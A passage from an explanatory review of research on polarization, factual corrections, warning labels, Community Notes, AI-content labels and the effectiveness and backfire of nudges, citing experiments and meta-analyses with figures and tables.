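| Broockman and Kalla | 5.8 hours of CNN a week | Payment and quizzes | Some moved towards CNN's coverage | Trump rated about 3 points lower |

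The findings disagree partly because Bail and colleagues measured only opinions, while Levy also measured feelings toward the other party. A Republican could become more conservative on taxes while coming to dislike Democrats less, and Bail and colleagues would have recorded only the first change. But Levy found no hardening of opinions, so the studies must also differ in some other way.

Levy offers two explanations. One is that opposing politicians and commentators annoy people more than opposing news outlets do. This is plausible, but the bots also retweeted media organizations, so the contrast is only partial. The other is that payment kept people reading material they would normally avoid. Conservatives who get upset by MSNBC would not have subscribed to it in Levy's experiment, whereas Bail and colleagues paid such people to keep reading. They also asked participants to switch off Twitter's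 ranking so that the bot's tweets would appear. The bot also supplied far more material, posting about 340 messages in two weeks, while Levy's offer of opposing outlets added about 31 posts to what people saw on their computers over the same period.

Broockman and Kalla's results suggest that payment alone does not explain the backfire. They paid strong conservatives to watch far more opposing material, and opinions moderated. But their participants had agreed to watch CNN before the random assignment, so the people most likely to be enraged by it had probably already declined. Bail and colleagues did not tell participants what the bot would retweet. Paid exposure may therefore backfire among people who would have refused had they known what they would see.

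The content may matter as much as the audience. An hour of news contains facts the viewer has not heard, while a politician's tweet often just states a position the reader already knows and rejects. No experiment has varied the source, the payment and the content separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Chance could also partly explain the result, which is based on 542 Republicans. None of the later experiments directly replicates it.

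The other evidence makes it unlikely that opposing views generally harden opinions. Even extreme material seldom seems to do so. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* was an experiment with 958 American survey respondents, and its full title includes the phrase "scarce boomerang effects".

### What people do when nobody pays them

Outside an experiment, people can block political accounts they dislike. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, measured how often they do. The researchers created bots that looked like ordinary people, each with a party preference, and had them follow randomly assigned users. These users had not volunteered and did not know they were in an experiment, which avoids one weakness of the studies on Facebook and Instagram. However, they were unusually political.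 The researchers found the first group by searching for tweets with campaign hashtags.

In the first experiment, in December 2020, 2,010 users were about 12 times more likely to block a bot from the other party than one from their own. In the second, in 2022, users were about 4 times more likely to block a bot from the other party than a politically neutral one. These ratios are large because users rarely blocked the comparison bots. The 5.7-percentage-point difference in the first experiment implies that about 6% of users blocked the opposing bot and about 0.5% blocked the one from their own party. In the second, about 9% blocked the opposing bot.

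Democrats blocked opponents more selectively than Republicans did. In the first experiment, Democrats were 26 times more likely to block a Republican bot than a Democratic one, whereas Republicans were about 3 times more likely to block a Democratic bot than a Republican one. The bots' behavior may explain much of this difference. They retweeted news outlets and politicians from their own side, and the Republican bots' retweets were lower in quality, more slanted and more toxic. In a survey experiment, Martel and colleagues showed people profiles without any posts and found no significant difference between the parties.

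In the surveys, 96 people chose to block an account. The most common main reason, given by 27%, was that they never wanted to see what the account posted. Only 5% mainly wanted to stop the account from seeing their own posts. So people seem to block opponents mainly to control their own feeds. This matters for efforts to correct falsehoods, because a user who has shared one may block an account from the other party before its correction arrives.

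Ranking software further reduces people's contact with opposing views. In Levy's experiment, people offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from those outlets in two weeks, while people offered opposing outlets saw 31. People were less willing to subscribe to opposing outlets, and they used Facebook less when offered them. But the largest cause of the gap was Facebook's algorithm, which showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even after they had subscribed. An intervention that only makes opposing views available is therefore more likely to fail because few people see them than because they provoke a backlash.

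### Do factual corrections strengthen false beliefs?

People often cite the Twitter experiment alongside a separate claim, that correcting a false belief makes it stronger. Bail and colleagues distinguished the two. Their bots supplied a month of political messages, most of which did not correct anything, and the researchers measured opinions about policy. Someone can accept a factual correction without changing their mind about the related policy.

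The claim about corrections comes largely from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave people a correction stating that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Conservatives who read it became more likely to believe that Iraq did have them. Nyhan and Reifler called this the backfire effect, and it became one of the best-known findings about misinformation.

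Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect across many more topics. In an early version of their work, described by Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 issues. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and a simpler version of it did not. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) expanded the work to five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, chosen because they were polarized and seemed most likely to produce backfire. No correction reliably backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

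Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested a broader version of the idea in three survey experiments published in 2020. They gave people evidence or arguments about gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no evidence that anyone's views moved in the opposite direction, even in conditions chosen to encourage it. The capital-punishment experiment, which Coppock also discusses in the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, redesigned a famous 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper. In that study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty all read one study on each side and then reported that their views had become more extreme. Because everyone read the same mixture, the effect of either piece of evidence could not be isolated. Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people read, and found that both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

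These are survey experiments, in which people read what researchers give them and answer questions straight away. They are good evidence of how people react to a correction they have read, but they don't show whether people would read it in their own feeds or remember it a month later.

Most researchers now think that factual corrections rarely backfire. Nyhan, who co-authored the original finding, writes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the effect was. He describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Swire-Thompson (2022) also describes a consensus that backfire occurs only in limited circumstances.

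### Small improvements that fade within two weeks

Even if opposing views and friendly messages seldom backfire, they may do too little to be worth the effort. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 25 studies of 77 ways to reduce hostility between the parties, including correcting misconceptions about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents, and showing party leaders calling for civility. On average, they improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), hostility had grown by more than that, 7%, between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone.

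Three-quarters of the improvement was gone after a week, leaving about 1.4 points. If the rest faded at the same rate, about 0.3 points would remain after two weeks, which fits the researchers' finding that the effects had almost disappeared by then. Surveying people immediately after the treatment therefore measures the effect at its peak.

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood also tested two ways to make the improvement larger or longer-lasting. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated the treatment later. Neither approach helped substantially. The researchers conclude that lasting change will probably require politicians to behave differently and incentives in politics and the media to change. According to Dartmouth, they still consider genuine dialogue the most effective single tool, though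 it is hard to provide on a large scale.

The booster result casts some doubt on the idea that a ranking system could reduce hostility by applying a mild treatment every day. It does not refute the idea, because a second message in a survey is a much weaker form of repetition than a permanently altered feed. Fading cannot explain the null result of Nyhan and colleagues, because they measured attitudes while Facebook was still showing people fewer like-minded posts.

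Harmful effects may fade too. Bail and colleagues stopped surveying people when the month with the bot ended, so nobody knows how long the Republicans' extra conservatism lasted. Broockman and Kalla did survey their Fox viewers again, and the viewers' shift in the opposite direction had almost vanished within two months.

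## Do labels, corrections and sharing prompts make things worse?

Warning labels and corrections usually lower belief in the false claims they target. They have a much weaker effect on what people read and post afterwards, and in one randomized field experiment people's later posts got slightly worse. Much of the other evidence comes from surveys or quasi-experiments, which compare groups that formed without random assignment.

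### Correcting strangers on Twitter

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized field experiment to test whether publicly correcting people improves what they share next. They selected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories, such as a claim that Donald Trump once evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. Bots that looked like ordinary users then replied to the false tweets, typically with a polite note that the article might not be true and a link to a page on Snopes, a fact-checking website. Twitter's security systems interfered before the bots had finished, so the bots sent only 1,586 corrections, of which 1,454 arrived.

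The researchers planned to correct everyone and randomly chose the day each person would receive the reply, so they could compare people who had just received a correction with similar people who had not yet received one.

People's retweets got slightly worse in the 24 hours after they were corrected. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1%, while the partisan slant of their retweets rose by slightly more than 1% and the toxicity of the language by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

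If a correction is meant to improve what the person shares, these corrections backfired. But the title of Vice's article, *Confronting Disinformation Spreaders on Twitter Only Makes It Worse*, overstates the result. In it, David Rand, one of the researchers, says only that corrections "slightly decreased" the quality of people's retweets. The experiment also didn't measure whether people stopped believing the false story, or whether anyone else who read the exchange learned from it. The benefit to those other readers could outweigh the harm from the corrected person's retweets the next day.

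Rand thinks retweets changed more than original tweets because people take time to write a tweet but only a second to retweet, so a distraction affects retweets more. He suspects the correction turned people's attention to social concerns such as embarrassment, rather than to accuracy, as the researchers had thought it might. Partisan anger is a less likely cause, because the effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to belong to the person's own party. Rand's explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure attention, and the difference between retweets and original tweets would need its own test.

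The corrections arrived unusually late, about 81 days after the original tweets, according to 1Cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, a reader's notes on the paper. A stranger who questions a three-month-old tweet may seem odder and more hostile than one who replies within the hour.

### Following someone before correcting them

People ignore most corrections from other users. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users would be more likely to respond to a correction from an account with a slight social tie to them. Some of the bots followed a user and liked three of their tweets the day before correcting them. The number of corrections, the 11 stories and the dates match the 2021 experiment, so the paper appears to be a further analysis of the same data, not an independent replication.

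When the bot belonged to the user's own party, the tie raised the chance of a response by 6.6 percentage points (p = 0.042). Negative responses, such as disputing the correction, accounted for 5.2 points of that increase. Positive ones, such as accepting the correction or deleting the false tweet, accounted for a non-significant 1.4 points. The difference between the two was not significant either, so the tie may have encouraged both kinds of response, but it did not clearly persuade anyone.

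The results for bots from the other party are harder to interpret because about 18% of corrections failed to arrive when such a bot had followed the user first, compared with 4–6% in the other groups. The researchers think many users had blocked the bot, as people often did in the researchers' later experiments on blocking. They had to adjust for the missing corrections statistically, which meant departing from their preregistered analysis.

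In a follow-up survey of 808 people, a social tie raised by 8.3 percentage points the share who said they would reply. In a second survey, of 1,606 people, respondents felt more obliged to answer someone who had followed them, whether or not the message was a correction. A reply sent out of obligation is weak evidence that someone is reconsidering a belief. Martel and colleagues argue that even a hostile reply can start a useful conversation, but they did not test this.

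### Community Notes and the people who receive them

X now relies on its users to correct posts. Volunteers write a note giving missing context, and X displays it under the post if contributors who have previously disagreed with each other rate it helpful. Meta has introduced a similar system, and YouTube and TikTok are testing their own.

Notes seem to work well on the posts that carry them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) cites several quasi-experiments in which displaying a note substantially reduced reposting and made authors more likely to delete the post. But X displays only a small proportion of the notes that volunteers write, and often after a delay.

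Chuai and colleagues then asked whether authors behave differently after receiving a note. Their study is also a quasi-experiment, covering 11.9 million posts by 19,854 accounts. They compared 29,049 posts that received a visible note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and followed the authors for four weeks before and after. They subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among authors with visible notes to remove any trend that affected both.

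After a first note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (interval −2.7% to +2.6%), a precise null result. The researchers also found no significant overall change in the number of misleading posts, as classified by a language model. These results agree with the null result for original tweets in the 2021 experiment. Because the researchers left out reposts, they can't tell whether notes also make people repost worse material.

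The note may have had the opposite of its average effect on the quarter of accounts whose posts had been most misleading beforehand. Their original posts rose by 10.2% (interval 3.6% to 17.2%), and their misleading posts rose by about 8.3%, though the evidence for the second increase is weaker. These accounts therefore seem to have posted more overall without becoming more misleading per post.

The result for the top quarter is more credible than most subgroup findings. The researchers tested 14 characteristics that might change how authors respond, and this one remained significant after they corrected for testing all 14 (p = 0.022). A second statistical method also showed an increase, of about 2.5 posts a week. But when they split the accounts at the median, the increase was 4.4% and was not significant under the second method.

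The lack of random assignment matters more. A note appears only when people with different views agree about it, so posts with visible notes may differ from the comparison posts in ways the researchers could not match for. They may have attracted more attention, for example, which could encourage an author to post more. X could settle the question by withholding a random sample of notes that qualified for display, but this would leave some misleading posts unmarked.

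### What warnings do to readers

Warnings have a clearer effect on readers than corrections have on authors, at least in surveys. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) describes 21 survey experiments in which Cameron Martel and David Rand showed true and false headlines to 14,133 Americans. For a random group, most of the false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning. The warnings reduced belief in the labelled headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. These are relative reductions, so if 30% of people would otherwise believe a headline, about 22% would believe it with a warning.

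Martel and Rand found that warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% among people with little trust in fact-checkers, a smaller benefit than among people with more trust. Some researchers had feared that warnings would backfire on people who distrust fact-checkers, as Republicans tend to do more than Democrats. Later research likewise found that factual corrections rarely strengthen the beliefs they address.

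*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) reports a survey experiment that compared warnings from several sources, including the platform, fact-checkers, other users and an AI system. Every type of warning lowered trust in false information, but some did not significantly lower people's intention to share it.

The figures from real platforms are harder to interpret. *Fact-checking works* (2024), from the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, cites Meta's report that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post decided not to after seeing a fact-checker's warning. Meta's figure has no control group, and some of those people would have changed their minds anyway, especially since the warning adds a step to sharing. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman analyzed Twitter's own warning labels and found no overall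 effect on how people interacted with posts, though well-explained warnings could reduce interaction.

### The implied truth effect

A warning on one false story might make people trust other false stories without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, named this side effect and measured it in two survey experiments. In the first, 5,271 people judged the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a four-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 ("not at all accurate") to 1 ("very accurate"). For a random group, half of the false headlines carried the "disputed" tag that Facebook had used after the 2016 election. In the second, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and three-quarters of the false ones carried a large red "FALSE" stamp.

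| Type of headline | Average accuracy rating (0 to 1), no warnings used | Average accuracy rating (0 to 1), warnings used | Would share, no warnings used | Would share, warnings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | 0.220 | 0.187 | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Belief in false headlines rose by only 0.009 on the scale. The effect on sharing was much larger, at 6.4 percentage points, but the researchers had told people in the second experiment that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. This made a missing stamp a strong hint that a headline was true. People scrolling through a real feed rarely know what share of the headlines has been checked.

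Pennycook and colleagues show that this inference can be perfectly rational. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers have examined a share c of all headlines and labelled every false one they found. If they make no mistakes, the reader's belief in a headline without a warning should be

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If readers initially give each headline a 50% chance of being true (p = 0.5) and fact-checkers catch 20% of false headlines (c = 0.2), belief in a headline without a warning rises from 50% to about 56%. Belief in the false headlines that fact-checkers caught falls to zero. Average belief across all false headlines is therefore 0.8 × 56%, or about 44%, down from 50%. In this simple model, warnings always reduce average belief in false headlines if readers know how much fact-checkers have covered.

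The danger comes from readers who overestimate how many headlines fact-checkers have examined. If a reader thinks the share is 75% when it is only 5%, belief in headlines without a warning rises to 80%, and average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 76%. Some people do make this kind of mistake. In the first experiment, 21.5% of the subset of participants who were asked said they thought the headlines without a tag had passed a check.

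In both experiments, warnings still did more good than harm. The average accuracy rating of false headlines, with or without warnings, fell from 0.220 to 0.208, and the percentage people would share fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the side effect stayed the same size at any level of coverage, warnings would do more harm than good if fact-checkers labelled fewer than about 21% of false headlines (for belief) or 32% (for sharing). The side effect should shrink as labels become rarer, so the true thresholds are probably lower. How much lower depends on whether people notice that labels are rare.

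Adding labels to true stories removes the ambiguity. A third group in the second experiment saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines. That group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps. However, fact-checkers would have to spend time confirming true stories.

The experiments are also evidence against the theory that people reject warnings about stories they want to believe. The red stamp reduced people's willingness to share false headlines that favoured their own side from 33.7% to 16.7%, a larger drop than for headlines favouring the other side.

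### Three weeks of source labels in the browser

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested labels in a field experiment that paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates news sites. In search results and social media feeds, NewsGuard puts a green shield beside links to reliable sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. Because it labels reliable sites too, it is less likely to cause the implied truth effect.

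The experiment ran in May and June 2020. The final survey included 3,337 people, 968 of whom had also shared their browsing records. After about three weeks, people with the extension were reading no less news from unreliable sites and no more from reliable ones. They were no better at rejecting popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and they trusted the news media no more than before.

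These null results are fairly precise. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting effects of about 0.065 SD on attitudes and 0.089 SD on browsing. Low uptake of the extension doesn't explain them either. It was working for 95% of the treatment group at the start, and 80% passed a second check in the final week, so an estimate for people who kept it would be only about a quarter larger.

A more likely reason is that most people had little to improve. In the weeks before the experiment, more than 65% of those with browsing records had visited no unreliable news sites, so the red shields had nothing to steer them away from. The average reliability score of the news people read was already 87.6 out of 100. The removal of untrustworthy sources on Facebook had the same problem, because people saw little of that content to begin with.

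Aslett and colleagues looked at the tenth of participants who had been getting the least reliable news. Among those given the NewsGuard extension, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% relative to the control group. It was 8.6% higher in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging and the free labels disappeared. The researchers suggest that people had gradually learned which sites to avoid.

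That would be a valuable result, because these are the people a platform most wants to reach, but the evidence is weak. A tenth of 968 is about 97 people, split between two groups. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and they made 100 estimates, covering ten groups, five measures and two periods. About five of those would be significant by chance if the labels did nothing. A new experiment that recruits only heavy readers of unreliable sites could test the idea better.

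In the survey experiments, people are asked to judge a dozen or more headlines, so they look at every label, and the researchers make sure that many of the headlines are false. People browsing normally see false stories much less often, and they pay attention to the labels much less often too.

### A pause before retweeting

A platform can also try to slow people down without telling them anything about a post. In October 2020, shortly before the US election, Twitter changed its retweet button so that it first prompted people to add a comment. They could leave the comment blank and retweet as usual.

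The economists Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales found that Twitter's prompt reduced news sharing, more for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones. Their study is a quasi-experiment because Twitter introduced the prompt for everyone at once. As with Facebook's 2018 ranking change, comparing sharing before and after cannot fully separate the prompt's effect from that of the election campaign.

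Still, the result shows how a neutral rule can have a partisan effect. The prompt treated every outlet alike, but if an extra step deters one side's readers more than the other's, that side's news spreads less. Twitter wanted people to think before sharing, and an uneven fall in sharing was at best a side effect.

The content of a prompt probably matters too. In earlier work by Rand and colleagues, neutral reminders about accuracy improved the quality of the news people shared, according to MIT News. Unlike a public correction, a private reminder doesn't challenge a particular person's tweet in front of others. The two experiments did not compare these approaches directly, but the difference fits Rand's view that embarrassment draws attention away from accuracy.

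### Labels on AI-generated content

Governments and platforms have begun to require labels on images and text made with AI. A label can show how something was made or warn that it might mislead, and readers don't always distinguish the two.

In two survey experiments, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*) showed 7,579 Americans real social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label that said an image was made with AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD. But labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

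All of the images were misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement, but the same loss is a harmful side effect when the content is accurate. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports survey experiments in which participants doubted AI-labeled headlines even when they were true or written by humans. Participants assumed that AI had produced the whole story.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found a similar penalty in a survey experiment with 3,861 British adults recruited from a random sample of addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, which for half of them ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy. It did not change their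 support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

The researchers had predicted that the label would do more damage if people first read about how widely news organizations use AI, but it did less. Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT every week. If familiarity with AI reduces the penalty, both the penalty and the protection that a bare "AI-generated" label gives against misleading images may be smaller now.

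Incomplete labelling could also create a version of the implied truth effect, in which people assume that an image without a label is a genuine photograph. Someone who makes a fake to deceive people has an incentive to leave the label off. A labelling rule that only honest users follow could therefore lower trust in accurate AI-assisted work and make the most harmful fakes more convincing.

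## Why do nudges shrink or reverse outside the studies that recommended them?

Warning labels worked well in surveys but much less well in people's own browsers. Nudges also tend to have smaller effects once governments adopt them, and in this case researchers have measured the drop and explained most of it. A few nudges have moved people in the wrong direction.

### From academic journals to government letters

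Since 2015, two American "nudge units" have applied behavioural science to public services and kept a record of every trial, including the failures. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 of the units' randomized trials with 26 from academic journals. The units mostly changed letters, emails and postcards. In one trial, a unit simplified and personalized an email asking members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. Every trial had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether people re-enrolled, so the effects below are percentage-point changes in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged.

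| | Published academic trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | About 23.5 million |
| Share who acted in the control group | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect | +8.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Median effect | +4.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that the median trial could detect four times out of five | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

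On average, the published nudges looked six times as effective. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. In nine of the journal papers, the strongest result was less than one standard error above the threshold for significance, while in only two was it less than one standard error below. They estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to reach publication as a trial with one. Correcting for this lowers the published average from 8.7 points to 3.9, so selective publication accounts for

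(8.7 − 3.9) ÷ (8.7 − 1.4) = 66%

of the gap. When they also took account of the kind of nudge, the share rose to 77%.

Small samples worsened the distortion from selective publication. A trial that can reliably detect 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.25, so an estimate has to exceed 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive estimate from such a trial is at least three times the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what would have happened if journals had filtered the nudge units' results in the same way. The average effect would have appeared as 2.4 points, or 3.4 if the trials had also been as small as the academic ones. Without the filter, small trials would still have averaged 1.4 points, because overestimates and underestimates would have balanced out.

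Differences in design explain most of the remaining gap, about a fifth of the total. Researchers delivered 28% of the published nudges in person, while the units delivered less than 1% of theirs that way. Governments can reach a million people much more easily in writing than in person. Researchers also redesigned the choice itself more often, for example by requiring people to make an active decision. Such redesigns averaged 7 points even in the units' own trials. Having academics involved made no visible difference. In the federal unit, trials with a professor on the team averaged 0.98 points, against 1.02 for all its trials.

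This split is approximate. The standard error on the 66% is 26 percentage points, and the corrected academic average of 3.9 points is not significantly different from 1.4. The units also did not repeat the published nudges, so the comparison can't show how much the effect of any particular nudge would shrink. An effect of 1.4 points can still be worth having. If an agency is already sending a million letters, better wording with that effect would lead another 14,000 people to act at almost no cost.

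### Does the average nudge work at all?

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) had reached a more favourable conclusion in a much larger academic review, *The effectiveness of nudging*. They pooled about 450 results from more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 SD, revised from 0.45 in the first published version. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, so they recalculated the average assuming moderate or severe bias. But they thought the data only partly supported severe bias, and they kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

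Two teams published replies that reanalyzed the same data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, argued that the bias was severe by the usual standards. They averaged many statistical models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some models estimated how much less likely non-significant results were to be published, and others estimated how effects grew as studies became less precise. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for the bias.

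| Analysis | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, moderate bias assumed | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, severe bias assumed | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 (interval 0.00 to 0.14) |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 (interval 0.00 to 0.24) |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |

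The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than their results justify. This matters because many readers never get past a title, as *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out. With all the results included, the data were about equally likely whether the average effect was zero or not, so they don't settle the question. With only the most precise result from each study, the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. Of the three broad types of nudge they compared, the evidence against an effect was clearest for those that provide information, at 34 to one. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, so the effect could be absent or large.

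The corrections may also be too large. They largely treat the bigger effects in small studies as a product of bias, but some of those effects could be real, since small studies can use face-to-face contact and other intensive treatments. DellaVigna and Linos give a similar warning about one of their own tests. Their comparison is less affected because the nudge units' results needed no correction.

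Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to both sides' averages because the studies were too different to pool. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that this variation was an important issue. They had already written in their original reply that some nudges might work even if the average effect was zero.

The nudge units' trials give some idea of this variation without distortion from selective publication. The results fit best if 78% of trials come from a group with an average effect of 0.35 points and the rest from a group averaging 5.1 points. The overall average of 1.4 points describes neither group well. Reminders to pay a sewer bill and emails inviting people to set up automatic payments for city bills were among the largest successes.

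Szaszi and colleagues say there is no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, but they name defaults as the exception. DellaVigna and Linos excluded these from their comparison, so the 1.4 points don't apply to defaults. Even a strong default can fall short of its purpose, as Croatia's organ-donation default did for several years.

### Newer reviews, and what a small effect is worth

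Reviews from 2025 and 2026 have not ended the dispute. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was small and positive, but could not be distinguished from zero after correction for publication bias. The meta-analyses probably share many studies, along with their biases, so combining them adds less evidence than the total number of studies implies. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for 144 estimates of climate-related behaviour.

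List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, make the best case for nudges. They argue that nobody can call an effect small without asking what else would achieve it. They collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes, and calculated how large a price change would have the same effect as the average nudge:

equivalent price change = effect of the nudge ÷ effect of a 1% price change

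The average nudge to save electricity cut household use by 4.75%. A 1% price rise cuts use by about 0.45%, so the nudge reduced use as much as a tax of roughly 11% would. By the same method, the average nudge to get a flu vaccination increased vaccination as much as a subsidy covering the whole price would.

These comparisons are only as reliable as the two averages behind them. In a trial with more than 600,000 American households, which Mertens and colleagues cite, regular letters comparing each household's energy use with its neighbours' cut consumption by 2%, less than half of the 4.75% average. By the formula, that is equivalent to a tax of about 4%. For flu vaccination, the average nudge raised uptake by 35%, but the median nudge raised it by only 18%. Using the median would reduce the equivalent subsidy from the full price to a little over half of it. The price effect for flu vaccination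 also comes from only nine estimates.

List and colleagues estimate that the best energy tax would produce about seven times the total benefit of the best energy nudge, because a tax can change behaviour much more. They do not present nudges as a substitute for taxes. Their argument makes a modest average effect look more valuable, but such an average can also hide people for whom the nudge made things worse.

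### How often do nudges backfire?

Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire. They assumed that the true effects of different nudges form a bell curve around the average and estimated how much of that curve lies below zero, rather than counting reversals. That share depends heavily on the average. Szaszi and colleagues note that if publication bias is severe, the average is 0.08 SD and 95% of effects lie within 1.00 SD of it. On those figures, about 44% of nudges would backfire. But much of the apparent spread may come from uneven publication bias, so neither percentage is reliable. Individual experiments give better evidence that reversals happen and some clues about who is affected.

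### Telling people what others do

The letters about neighbours' energy use are known to have the reverse effect on some households. In a field experiment reported in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) told households their neighbourhood's average energy use. Some households then used less, but those that had been using little began to use more. A household that learns it is below average also learns that it could use more and still be normal.

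Another version of the message added a sign of approval for using less energy. Schultz and colleagues recalled in 2018 that this eliminated the increase among low users. This result also helps rule out regression to the mean, which should have raised low users' consumption equally with or without the sign of approval.

A utility that looked only at total consumption could miss the reversal. Suppose half of its households use 30 units a day and cut that by 5%, while the other half use 10 units and increase that by 5%. The first group saves 1.5 units per household and the second adds 0.5, so total use still falls by 2.5%. Preventing the increase would raise the saving to 3.75%.

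A comparison can also discourage people who are far behind. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions*, sent low-saving employees a simplified form for joining their employer's retirement plan or increasing their contributions. For a random subset, the form also included information about coworkers of a similar age, such as the share who belonged to the plan (77% to 93%, depending on age). Everyone received the simplified form, so any difference between the groups came from the coworker information.

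Telling employees how many of their colleagues were already saving lowered saving among unionized employees whom the company did not enrol in the plan automatically. It had no significant effect on employees who had previously opted out of automatic enrolment. One plausible explanation is that people who learn that nine in ten of their colleagues are already saving feel too far behind to bother. The two groups differed in both union membership and automatic enrolment, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other is also weak evidence that the groups respond differently.

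Both experiments gave readers true information about a common behaviour, but the readers differed in where they stood relative to the average. A trial on people mostly on one side of the average could therefore mispredict how everyone else would respond.

### Death counts on Texas roads

The most serious apparent reversal involves road signs. For one week each month, Texas displayed the year's road death toll so far on electronic highway signs, for example "1,669 deaths this year on Texas roads". Officials hoped these "in your face" messages would make drivers more careful and save lives, according to the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute.

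Hall and Madsen (2022), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, found that crashes instead increased during campaign weeks, by 1.52% within 5 km after a sign and 1.35% within 10 km. The signs did not show the death count throughout those weeks, so Hall and Madsen also estimated the effect of displaying it, a 4.5% increase over 10 km. The 1.35% estimate is like an intention-to-treat effect and the 4.5% estimate is like a complier effect. Their ratio, 0.30, implies that a campaign week raised the chance that a sign was showing the message by about 30 percentage points.

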